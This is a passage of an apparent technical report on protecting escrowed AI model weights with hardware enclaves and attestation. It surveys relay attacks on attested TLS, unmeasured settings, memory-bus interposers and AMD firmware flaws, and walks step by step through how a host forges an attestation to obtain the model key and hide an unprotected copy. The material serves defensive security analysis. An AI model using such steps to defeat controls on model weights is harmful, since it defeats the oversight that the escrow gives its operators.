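|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machine | Nobody | Anyone's Intel server could produce the same report |
| Google Cloud, Confidential Space | Google, in a signed token | It runs only containers, and the key service has to rely on Google's own verifier |
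| Azure | Microsoft, through a certificate for a virtual security chip | The processor measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's operating system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS, in the attestation itself | There is no memory encryption, so it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access |

AWS's attestation is the easiest to check because one chain of signatures covers both the software and the operator. For Azure's, the verifier must follow two certificate chains and replay a boot log.

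According to Flashbots, each ordinary Google virtual machine has a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loads at startup. Google signs a certificate for the TPM, which names the virtual machine and the customer's project. But an attacker could run the enclave at home, rent a genuine Google machine, and forward every TPM query to the rented machine.

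Flashbots designed a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to prevent this. The enclave includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation, and the verifier checks that the TPM and the enclave recorded matching boot measurements. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. The delay doesn't matter for an escrow that releases a key once a fortnight. Access is a more serious obstacle, because the cloud company has to give customers access to the TPM, and not all cloud companies do.

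Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The machine generates an identifier, the PIID, when it first boots. Intel signs a manifest that ties the PIID to the permanent identifiers of the machine's processors, which the cloud company can compare with its purchase records. The company then signs an endorsement containing the PIID and its own name. Attestations from the machine carry the same PIID, so a verifier only has to check that it matches the one in the endorsement. When the company sells the machine, it performs a factory reset, which creates a new PIID that doesn't match the old endorsement.

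The scheme relies on the company remembering to reset each server before it leaves the data centre. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines no way to revoke a single endorsement within the scheme, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. A server that left without a reset could therefore pass as the cloud company's for years. The paper recommends shorter periods. It also allows one organisation to sign for a machine that another owns, so a release authority has to decide whose signatures it accepts.

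POE was still new in 2026. Its specification is a July draft, and according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an undated forum post by Benny_Intel, the first release of Intel's tool could only extract identifiers. By September, Sakurai described POE as part of Intel's standard attestation software. POE covers only Intel's SGX and TDX. On AMD's chips, the signing keys that AMD derives for each registered cloud company can serve the same purpose, but it isn't clear that other organisations can get them.

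Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation endorse Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The organisation signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. TEE Anchor uses the chip identifier rather than an attestation key because attestation keys change with every firmware update. The organisation can revoke a certificate itself. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

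This suits an escrow well, because the release authority could be the organisation that signs. An escrow needs only a few machines, so inspectors could visit them, record the identifiers of the processors and GPUs, seal the cabinets and accept requests only from those chips. They would still have to keep watch afterwards, because an endorsement identifies a chip but does not track its location, and the identifiers would still match if someone carried the server out of the building.

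### The machine at the other end of the connection

Services usually send secrets over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In attested TLS, the server also supplies an attestation, and the client must check that the attestation and the connection belong to the same machine.

Slides by Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, show how this can fail, with a decryption key as an example of the secret at stake. In an escrow, the attack would work as follows:

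1. The key service connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be an approved enclave, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave, which returns a genuine attestation.
3. The attacker forwards the attestation to the key service, which accepts it.
4. The key service sends the decryption key over the encrypted connection, which ends at the attacker's machine.

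The nonce does not prevent relaying, because the relayed attestation really is recent. Relaying can also succeed when the enclave includes something specific to the connection in its attestation. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven ways of doing this during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a TLS connection. Four use a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or a value that TLS derives early in the handshake. The other three combine these values. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, and proved each one insecure against relaying. The underlying paper was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a security conference.

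Some of these attacks are harder than others. If the attestation includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The official entry for the vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, describes relaying "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Sakurai argues that, if the enclave's software is sound, an attacker can get this key only through physical access, so checking who owns the machine would also stop the relay. Sardar and colleagues reply that the key may also be predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they do not show that it exposed any attested TLS system. A release authority can't easily rule out such faults in advance, so it should prefer a protocol that stays secure even if an attacker obtains this key.

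Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation to after the handshake, when the two ends of the connection share a secret and the enclave can tie its attestation to it. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the key service and the enclave, with different secrets, so an attestation forwarded from the enclave doesn't match the key service's secret. When Sardar presented this remedy in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), it was still undergoing detailed formal analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a system for attesting that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the enclave. The system holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds and requires no changes to existing applications.

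The affected products include several that an escrow might have used:

| Product | Position in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's shared implementation | Archived in July |
| Cocos AI | Published two further critical flaws in August |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Still vulnerable |
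| Meta's private AI service | Still vulnerable |

Cocos AI's developers had already changed their design. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the design now achieves "Level 2" binding. On Sardar and colleagues' scale, level 2 ties the attestation to the keys that protect the handshake, but a decryption key would be sent under the application keys, which belong to level 3. Sardar and colleagues doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3. One of the August flaws was simpler, in that Cocos AI's software could accept an attestation with an empty binding field on AMD machines.

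The key-release protocol of Pattern Labs and Anthropic is less exposed than these products. Its key service encrypts the data key with the public key in the attestation, so an attacker who forwards a genuine attestation receives a data key that only the genuine enclave can decrypt. This protection also fails if the enclave's private key leaks, so the enclave should generate a new key pair for every request. Key-holders who protect their shares only with the connection's encryption lack this second layer. They should encrypt each share to the enclave's public key and also require attestation after the handshake.

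All these checks depend on the verifier's own software. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a high-severity flaw in the library that many verifiers use to check its attestations (Intel, 2026). A key service without the update might have accepted a report it should have rejected.

### What the hash does not cover

The host operator supplies many things to an enclave besides its program, and any of them may affect how the program behaves. On Linux, for example, an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts) can make the program load an extra library. If the hash covers the program but not its environment, the operator could set such a variable to load a library that copies out the weights. The measurement would still match the approved one, so the key service would send the key.

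Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the design of the private AI service that Meta runs for WhatsApp. According to Gloria Z, the audit strongly emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement must include any feature flag, environment variable or start-up argument that affects the promised behaviour. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. Sardar and colleagues warn that security reviews often omit formal analysis and can miss subtle flaws, and they still list Meta's service as vulnerable to relaying.

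An unmeasured setting could be especially damaging with a modular model. GRAM puts sensitive subjects in removable modules, and one weights file could contain the virology module even when it is switched off. If the measurement doesn't cover the switch, an operator permitted to run the model only without virology could turn the module on without changing the hash of the program or the model.

The model's hash can also be incomplete. Gloria Z warns that two significantly different models could get the same hash if the scheme does not fully specify the order of the weights, or checks them too early in loading. For example, some systems convert weights to a less precise number format as they load, so a check before that step would not cover the numbers the model actually uses. The enclave should hash the weights in their final form, together with the settings that determine how the model uses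 them.

BadAML attacks a virtual machine through its ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system at startup. The host supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs. The Ritual essay explains that these programs can read and write any of the virtual machine's memory, including the private encrypted pages. The hardware does not prevent this, because the access comes from inside the enclave. Edgeless Systems reproduced the whole attack on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. In an escrow, the approved software would start normally, obtain the key and decrypt the weights, while a program in the host's tables copied them to memory that the host could read.

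The remedy is to measure the tables and compare them with known values. Intel's TDX firmware can add them to the boot record if the operator configures it to. However, the Ritual essay found that on Google Cloud the tables arrived through an unmeasured route and that Google published no signed values to compare them with. Publishing the firmware's source code would not fix this, since the harmful program could be in the tables. Alternatively, a release authority could require an operating system that keeps programs in the tables from accessing private memory.

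Even a complete measurement at startup can go out of date. Someone who later takes over the operating system can replace a library or alter a configuration file without changing the original hash. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk. The measured start-up command contains a commitment to a configuration file, and a small program that runs first enforces the file's requirements. The program also collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report. An escrow could have the same program reject any setting the file doesn't list, which is safer than trying to list every dangerous setting.

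In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, whose generated policies for specifying permitted software images missed some substitutions. A release authority should therefore test its checks by changing one input at a time, such as an argument, a table or a file, and confirming that the key service refuses each altered version.

### Approved code that is unsafe

Even a perfect measurement does not show that the approved program is safe, so reviewers have to read and test the source code to find any bug that leaks the weights before anyone approves the hash. Gloria Z recommends a stripped-down system with no remote login, package manager or other tools that could alter it while it runs. The GPU driver still requires an operating system kernel, so some of the most complex code cannot be removed.

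Finding a flaw in a program doesn't change its hash, so the release authority has to keep its list of approved programs up to date, and do the same for firmware. Gloria Z argues that once a firmware flaw is public and a fix exists, auditors should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. In an escrow, the key service should then refuse new requests from those machines.

### The second virtual machine

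An attestation covers one enclave. The hypervisor can start another confidential virtual machine on the same server, and neither virtual machine can inspect the other. The server might therefore run the approved model with every safeguard in one virtual machine and a different model with no safeguards in the other.

This does not by itself give anyone the escrowed key. The second machine would have to make its own request, and the key service would reject it if the software was different or the single-use number had already been used for another release. But the escrow controls only the copy it encrypted. If the developer secretly kept an unencrypted copy, or trained a similar model, it could run either one in the second virtual machine while the first produced valid attestations.

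A release authority that wants to exclude this has to account for the whole facility's computing power. Gloria Z divides the task into checking that a company's declarations of its AI work are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation helps with the first two. Completeness is harder, as a rough calculation shows. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1% of its capacity amounts to

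0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate, hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. An inspector who accounted for 99% of the computing would therefore still miss a substantial training run.

Several checks could narrow the gap. Training and answering queries have different patterns of power use and network traffic, so meters outside the computers could reveal work that does not match the declarations. An inspector could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights it is supposed to hold, which it could not finish in time if it had other data loaded. For a sample of declared jobs, the inspector could repeat the computation inside an enclave and compare the results without seeing the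 users' data. To cheat, an operator would have to keep a false account consistent across all these checks.

Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried promising enclave-based methods with a small model inside a processor's enclave, but still need to test them on frontier models and in production. More detailed monitoring can also weaken secrecy, because a chip's performance counters may leak information about the protected computation. For an escrow, power and network meters at the edge of the building are the safer starting point, since they need no access to the enclave. They would not detect work on undeclared chips in another building.

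## What can someone with physical access do?

Attestation is only useful if the processor keeps its signing key secret and records measurements correctly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone who can open the server can obtain the key and falsify the measurements. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the encrypted data passing through. Without breaking the cipher itself, their four attacks exploit two weaknesses that server processors have because the designers wanted enclaves with much more memory.

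DDR4 in the table is an older type of memory, while current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Enclaves attacked | Equipment cost | Access to the machine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Protected SGX memory read and changed |
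| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Stolen Intel key, forged reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | One brief visit | Victim's memory copied, false measurement signed |

The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee. A news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. Even the longer figure is much shorter than a two-week release, and shortening the release to one day would make no practical difference.

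TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the operating system or hypervisor. A burglar would have to obtain that separately, but the host operator already has it.

### WireTap and repeated ciphertext

The first weakness is deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose an enclave copies the digits of a secret number, one after another, into a single memory cell. (Real blocks hold 16 bytes, and the ciphertexts here are invented.)

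| Digit written | Ciphertext with deterministic encryption | Ciphertext if every write had a new version number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5D | 5D |
| 0 | A8 | 31 |
| 2 | 5D | C6 |
| 1 | 13 | 8F |

Someone watching the bus can tell from the middle column that the first and third digits are equal. If the program had earlier written the known values 0, 1 and 2 to the same cell, the watcher would have seen A8, 13 and 5D, and could now use them to read the secret as 2021 without the encryption key. The watcher learns nothing from the last column, because no ciphertext repeats.

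The dictionary only works for data with few possible values. It would reveal little about a model's weights, since a block of sixteen one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values and will rarely match anything the attacker has seen before. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because a program that signs a message often processes its key a few bits at a time, so each step has only a handful of possible results. Programmers write such code to take the same time whatever the key is, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that deterministic encryption lets an attacker get around that precaution.

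WireTap used this method to extract the key that signs SGX attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, could then produce reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. One was the test version of Secret Network, which keeps its users' data confidential with a master secret held in enclaves. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the network and received the master secret, from which the network derives its keys.

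That is very close to what an escrow's key service does, so the result is direct evidence that a forged report can obtain a real secret. The researchers recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a machine that passes attestation. An escrow in which people approve each release already follows this advice.

### Battering RAM and old data

The second weakness is a lack of freshness, which means the processor accepts an old ciphertext as current. Suppose an enclave keeps three numbers in memory and a user has one query left. Each cell of the table shows a ciphertext, with the number it decrypts to in brackets.

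| Memory cell | Before the last query | After the last query | After an attacker restores one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| User number | 6E (4) | 6E (4) | 6E (4) |
| Queries left | 1B (1) | 92 (0) | 1B (1) |
| Day of the release | D4 (9) | D4 (9) | D4 (9) |

The processor decrypts 1B correctly and allows another query. It cannot detect the change, because 1B is the encryption of 1 at that address. The attacker only needs to know that 1B was there earlier, not what it means.

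Battering RAM exploits this by redirecting protected addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Intel (2025), the researchers, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, could read and write anywhere in SGX's protected memory. The attack also compromises SEV-SNP.

The same team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven says the new attack, Battering RAM, shows that the hardware is still vulnerable. Its interposer behaves like an ordinary component until the attacker flips a switch, so a check before then won't detect it.

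Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode gives some protection against redirected addresses by adding a short check value to each line of memory. Intel offers it on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, whereas the researchers attacked 3rd-generation ones. DDR5 also organises its commands differently, which makes this kind of redirection impractical. So for about a year, a release authority could hope that newer servers would at least prevent attackers from altering memory.

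### TEE.fail and the stolen Intel key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap's passive method to DDR5 memory. They note that earlier work put the cost of watching a memory bus at around $170,000. They did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

The researchers mainly targeted a small Intel program that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. It runs in its own enclave and has a key that Intel has certified as belonging to the processor it runs on. The researchers recovered this key by watching a single signing operation. They could then certify their own signing keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer, without an enclave.

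The processor was fully updated, and Intel's verification service gave it "UpToDate" status, the highest level of trust. The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and the report still passed at that level. A key service would reject those measurements because they are not on its approved list, but a forger who wanted the key would copy the approved ones.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's protection without breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues found they could present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They tested this with two applications, a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, that use dstack, a software kit for running programs in TDX. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave protection. The processor's enclave is supposed to guarantee that the GPU's report belongs to the same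 machine, so once the processor's report is false, a genuine GPU report no longer shows which machine the GPU is in.

The result for AMD is narrower. Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the bus. The researchers used the ciphertext to extract a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's attestation key or forge an AMD report.

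An escrow on AMD chips could still be compromised, because an attacker may not need a forged report. With Secret Network, the researchers also took a private key directly from the application's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. In the key-release protocol of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a host operator who extracted the enclave's temporary private key could decrypt the key service's reply. Whether that key leaks depends on how the software is written. The enclave may use it only once, but a single operation was enough to reveal Intel's key.

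### DDRop and the lost writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that active attacks still work on DDR5, despite hopes that it would stop them. The attack uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard chosen writes. The processor does not detect this, and the next read returns the old data. In the example of the three numbers, the 0 would never reach memory and the count would stay at 1.

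The parts for one device cost $159 when ordered for a batch of ten, excluding assembly and development. The researchers published the designs, so others can skip most of the development work. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to read it, which an observant operator might notice. An attacker can install DDRop in minutes and do the rest in software.

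The most serious results concern Intel's TDX, which keeps a set of page tables that determine which physical memory each confidential virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted software fills each new table with empty entries, but DDRop drops those writes. Data that the attacker prepared earlier stays in place, and the processor treats it as a valid table. The attacker can then give their own virtual machine access to any address in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

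They used this access in two ways. In the first, the attacker targets someone else's virtual machine. TDX keeps a record of each machine's settings, including whether it is in debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. The attacker can overwrite this record but does not have the key that encrypts it, so the new contents decrypt to random noise. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If the attempts are independent and the attacker undoes each failure, the chance of success is 87.5% within three attempts and 99.9% within ten. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in readable form and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation shows no sign of the attack.

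For an escrow, this means the host operator could steal the model even if every step of a release is carried out correctly. The approved program starts, the holders approve it, and the key goes to a genuine enclave. The host operator then copies the key out of memory. Those few dozen bytes are enough to decrypt the model, because the host already has the encrypted files. NVIDIA's current design also passes the decrypted weights through the processor's enclave on their way to the GPU, so the host could copy them there instead.

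In the second use, the attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they choose and overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved program. When a verifier asks for a report, Intel's software signs one containing the false measurement. The attacker has not stolen a key, and the signature is genuine and comes from the chip it is attributed to.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode stops the first of these attacks but not the second. It detects changes made under the wrong key, but in the second attack the attacker's virtual machine uses its own key. A release authority that required this mode would prevent attackers from reading legitimate enclaves through debug mode, but it could still send the decryption key to the attacker's virtual machine.

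The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers consider DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also affects SEV-SNP, but the forged measurement was demonstrated on TDX.

### How a forged report obtains the model's key

Suppose a host operator has permission to run an escrowed model in an enclave for two weeks but wants to keep it for good. It already has the encrypted weights on its disks, and it has extracted the attestation key from one of its Intel processors, as in TEE.fail. Instead of starting the approved program, it generates a temporary key pair on an ordinary computer, puts the public key in a forged attestation report, and sends the report to the key service.

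| What the key service checks | Why the request passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The stolen key has a genuine Intel certificate |
| Revocation | Nobody has reported the theft, so the certificate is still valid |
| Firmware status | The processor is fully updated |
| Nonce | The host copies the new nonce into the report before signing it |
| Measurement | The host copies the approved value |
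| GPU attestation | A genuine GPU in another computer supplies it |
| Approval and single-use number | The host really has permission, and this is its first request |

The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, sends it to the host and logs one normal release. The host decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and then has the whole model as ordinary files. The time limit, query limit and answer filter don't apply, because they were part of the approved program, which never ran.

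The host can also hide what it has done by running the copied model on unprotected machines and answering the approved user's queries from there. If the user's software requests an attestation, the host can forge one.

Dividing the key among several holders does not prevent this, because every holder's server checks the same false report and sends its share. In the earlier example with five holders, the enclave had a 5% chance of being broken. If a hostile host with an interposer raises that to 50%, the total risk is 50.4% when three holders must agree and 50.0% when all five must. Human approval still helps against outsiders, who have no approved release to imitate, but not against the host in this example, which has a genuine one.

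A list of approved chips, or a signed endorsement of who has custody of them, protects against an attacker who extracts the key from a server they own. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists because they prevent unlisted processors from obtaining secrets. Neither measure protects against a host who extracts the key from an approved machine, because the forged report carries that machine's identity. They also don't protect against DDRop, in which the approved machine signs the false report itself.

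### Why the vendors do not plan a fix

Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel says it stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and does not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack of that name, which affects Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

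It may not be possible to fix existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. Chuang and colleagues think that encrypting large memories without these weaknesses needs more research.

When Intel fixes a firmware flaw, machines without the update lose their "UpToDate" status, and a key service can refuse them. Here there is no fix, so vulnerable machines keep the highest status and a key service can't use it to identify them.

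The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents, which do not promise protection against interposers. But many customers buy enclaves so that they do not have to trust whoever runs the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. Intel leaves it to the parties who rely on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. In an escrow, the release authority has to do this.

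### Guarded data centres

The vendors' answer is reasonable when the machine is in a well-run data centre and the attacker is an outsider, who would have to get the equipment past the guards. The Ritual essay calls such an attack "loud" and concludes that trusting a data centre's physical security is currently the most practical approach. An escrow also has few machines, so it can watch them closely.

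That argument was about TEE.fail. DDRop is harder to detect because the device is small, it does not slow the memory down, and the attacker does not have to return after installing it. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant an interposer, or swap in a modified memory module, while the server is in transit or being set up. In that case the attacker might never enter the data centre. Inspectors would need to examine the memory modules before sealing a cabinet, and guards who arrive with the model may come after the hardware has been tampered with.

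Guards are a much weaker safeguard when the host is the party that the escrow is supposed to restrain, as when a borrower runs a leased model on its own servers or a developer keeps the escrowed model in its own building. The guards then work for the host. The host's technicians open servers and replace memory as part of their normal jobs, so an order to do so need not arouse suspicion. They can practise on an identical machine before the release and install the device before the key arrives, and few of them would have to know what the device was for.

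An outside audit might find the device later. The Ritual essay notes that a factory reset would then make reports forged under the machine's old identity useless. This would protect the next model released to that machine, but not a model the host has already copied. A dishonest host also has no reason to perform the reset.

A release authority can recover some of the protection by choosing a host that is neither the developer nor the user and has no use for the model. A developer that wanted its model back would then have to bribe or deceive someone at another company and get past its guards. This choice also rules out leasing the model to run on a customer's premises, unless the release authority stations its own people beside the machines.

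## What can someone who controls only the software do?

Guards can stop someone from installing an interposer in a server, but they cannot see what an administrator does remotely. The host operator controls the hypervisor, which allocates memory and decides when each virtual machine runs. The operator also installs the boot firmware (the BIOS or UEFI), which configures the chip before other software starts, and chooses which devices to attach. An intruder who takes over the operator's management systems gets the same powers.

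Enclaves are supposed to withstand an attacker who controls only the software, so Intel and AMD treat a successful software attack as a flaw to be fixed, but they plan no fix for interposer attacks. Researchers published a series of these software flaws in 2025 and 2026, many of them in AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Attacks on the chip's start-up

SEV-SNP depends on its page-ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs about a billion entries, or 16 gigabytes. That is too large to fit on the chip, so the table is stored in ordinary memory. Once the table is complete, some of its entries prevent the hypervisor from writing to the pages that hold it.

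*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a catch-22 in setting up the table, which cannot protect itself until it is complete. AMD has a separate security processor on the chip, the PSP, fill in the table behind temporary barriers meant to block all other access. These barriers protected the memory but not the processor's caches, so a write that the hypervisor had left in a cache could reach the table after the barriers were removed. Changing one entry was enough to expose the rest of the table.

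With the table under their control, the researchers switched a running virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. As with DDRop, each attempt had a 50% chance of working, but attempts were fast enough to reach 99.9% success within 7.2 milliseconds. The victim could not notice, because it had already checked its attestation. The researchers also made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one, inserted their own code into a running machine, and returned a program's counter to an earlier value. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, all the generations that support SEV-SNP.

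The debug attack is the most direct threat to an escrow because it would let the host operator steal the decryption key from an approved enclave, as DDRop does, without having to open the server.

The Fabricked attack, made public in April 2026, targeted the same table in a different way. AMD's processor cores, memory, PSP and attached devices exchange data over an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, and the boot firmware sets some of its routes. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the PSP's firmware failed to verify a lock, so an administrator could change the routes to devices. Some of the PSP's writes then never reached memory, and the table kept its empty starting values. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gave a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, and that the attack succeeded every time.

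Mior followed in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected the PSP's writes into the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the PSP reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. The start-up therefore finished without errors, although part of the real table was never filled in, leaving "critical memory protections uninitialized" (*Mior*, 2026).

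The team then turned on debugging in a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests succeeded with Zen 5's optional ciphertext hiding on. That feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the PSP's debug commands decrypted the data for the attacker.

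Mior requires more access than RMPocalypse did. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. The researchers modified the BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked, and they tested a single Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but they had no setup for changing the BIOS on those chips. An intruder who controls only the hypervisor might therefore be unable to carry out the attack. A host operator who can install its own BIOS has the access this attack requires, and AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

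The same research group has published two more attacks on the PSP. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how a misconfigured interconnect causes the PSP to make privileged writes for the attacker. In *Staleus* (2026), the PSP and the main cores end up with different versions of the same memory, which lets the hypervisor forge a virtual machine's security data.

All of these attacks let a dishonest host prepare its machine before asking for a key. A release authority that inspects only the attestation would see a normal server. The authority could reduce the risk by installing the boot firmware itself and watching the machine start up, but it would also have to prevent the operator from restarting the machine afterwards.

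### Traces of data in the processor

A correctly configured enclave can still leak data. Processors save time by predicting what a program will need and working ahead, and a wrong prediction can leave traces of data that the program isn't allowed to read. In 2018, Foreshadow used such traces to read the memory of SGX enclaves, including Intel's attestation enclave, so an attacker could forge attestation reports.

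*SKYFALL*, published in the same week as Mior by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, shows that AMD's processors have a related problem. The cache uses a short hash of a value's address to predict where the value is stored. According to the paper, addresses in different memory can share a hash, so a malicious hypervisor can pick an address whose hash matches that of protected data and sample that data. AMD's fixes for earlier attacks of this kind, disclosed in July 2025, left gaps.

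An attacker who controls the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual cleanup. The Hacker News reports that researchers recovered register contents this way, along with a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

The key is the most relevant result for an escrow, because the enclave uses a similar kind of key to decrypt the weights. But the researchers made the test easier by changing the victim's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. In an escrow, that change would alter the measurement. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique, SEV-Step, to advance the virtual machine in tiny steps until the key appears. This is plausible, since the hypervisor controls when the machine runs, but it is harder than what they demonstrated. Erasing the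 key soon after loading the model gives only partial protection, because the hypervisor can pause the machine indefinitely before the key is erased.

A leak does not have to be fast to steal a key. Suppose an attacker can extract 1,000 bytes per second. A terabyte of weights would take

10¹² / 10³ = 10⁹ seconds

or about 32 years. A 32-byte key would take a thirtieth of a second, and the host already has the encrypted files.

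HyperTheft (2024) targeted the weights of neural networks running inside an enclave, using the ciphertext of the enclave's memory. In its ordinary configuration, SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor read this ciphertext, so the host can watch for repeated values, as WireTap did, but without an interposer. The attack infers the weights from these patterns without decrypting the memory, so it yields an estimate of the model rather than a copy of the files.

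It is a smaller threat to the models an escrow is likely to hold. A large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, whose protected memory the hypervisor cannot read. Stealing the key would also be much easier, and would give the attacker the exact weights.

Newer hardware largely closes this channel to software. Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, and Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis (2025) that SGX and TDX also restrict software from reading it. On AMD machines without the feature, the danger has grown since HyperTheft. *Heracles* (2025) describes how the hypervisor can move a protected page to new addresses, have the chip encrypt it again each time, and work out the page's contents from the results. A release authority using AMD chips should require ciphertext hiding.

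Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that would also work against interposers, which ciphertext hiding does not stop. Their design stores random numbers or counters in the part of memory that servers reserve for error correction, so that ciphertexts no longer repeat. They report an overhead of about 2%, even with integrity protection added. The design would need a change to the memory controller, so it cannot help servers already in use.

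### Patches and version numbers

Before a fix can protect an escrow, AMD must write new firmware or microcode and send it to server manufacturers, which include it in a BIOS update. The host operator must then install the update and restart the machine. After that, the chip's attestation contains a higher version number, and the key service can refuse keys to any machine with a lower one.

Refusing outdated firmware matters most, because a host that wants to attack the enclave has no reason to install the update. The host can't falsely claim to run the new version, since the chip's signing key depends on its firmware version. The table shows what AMD published for Fabricked, with the version numbers converted to decimal.

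| Server processors | Generation | Fix released | Lowest safe version in attestation |
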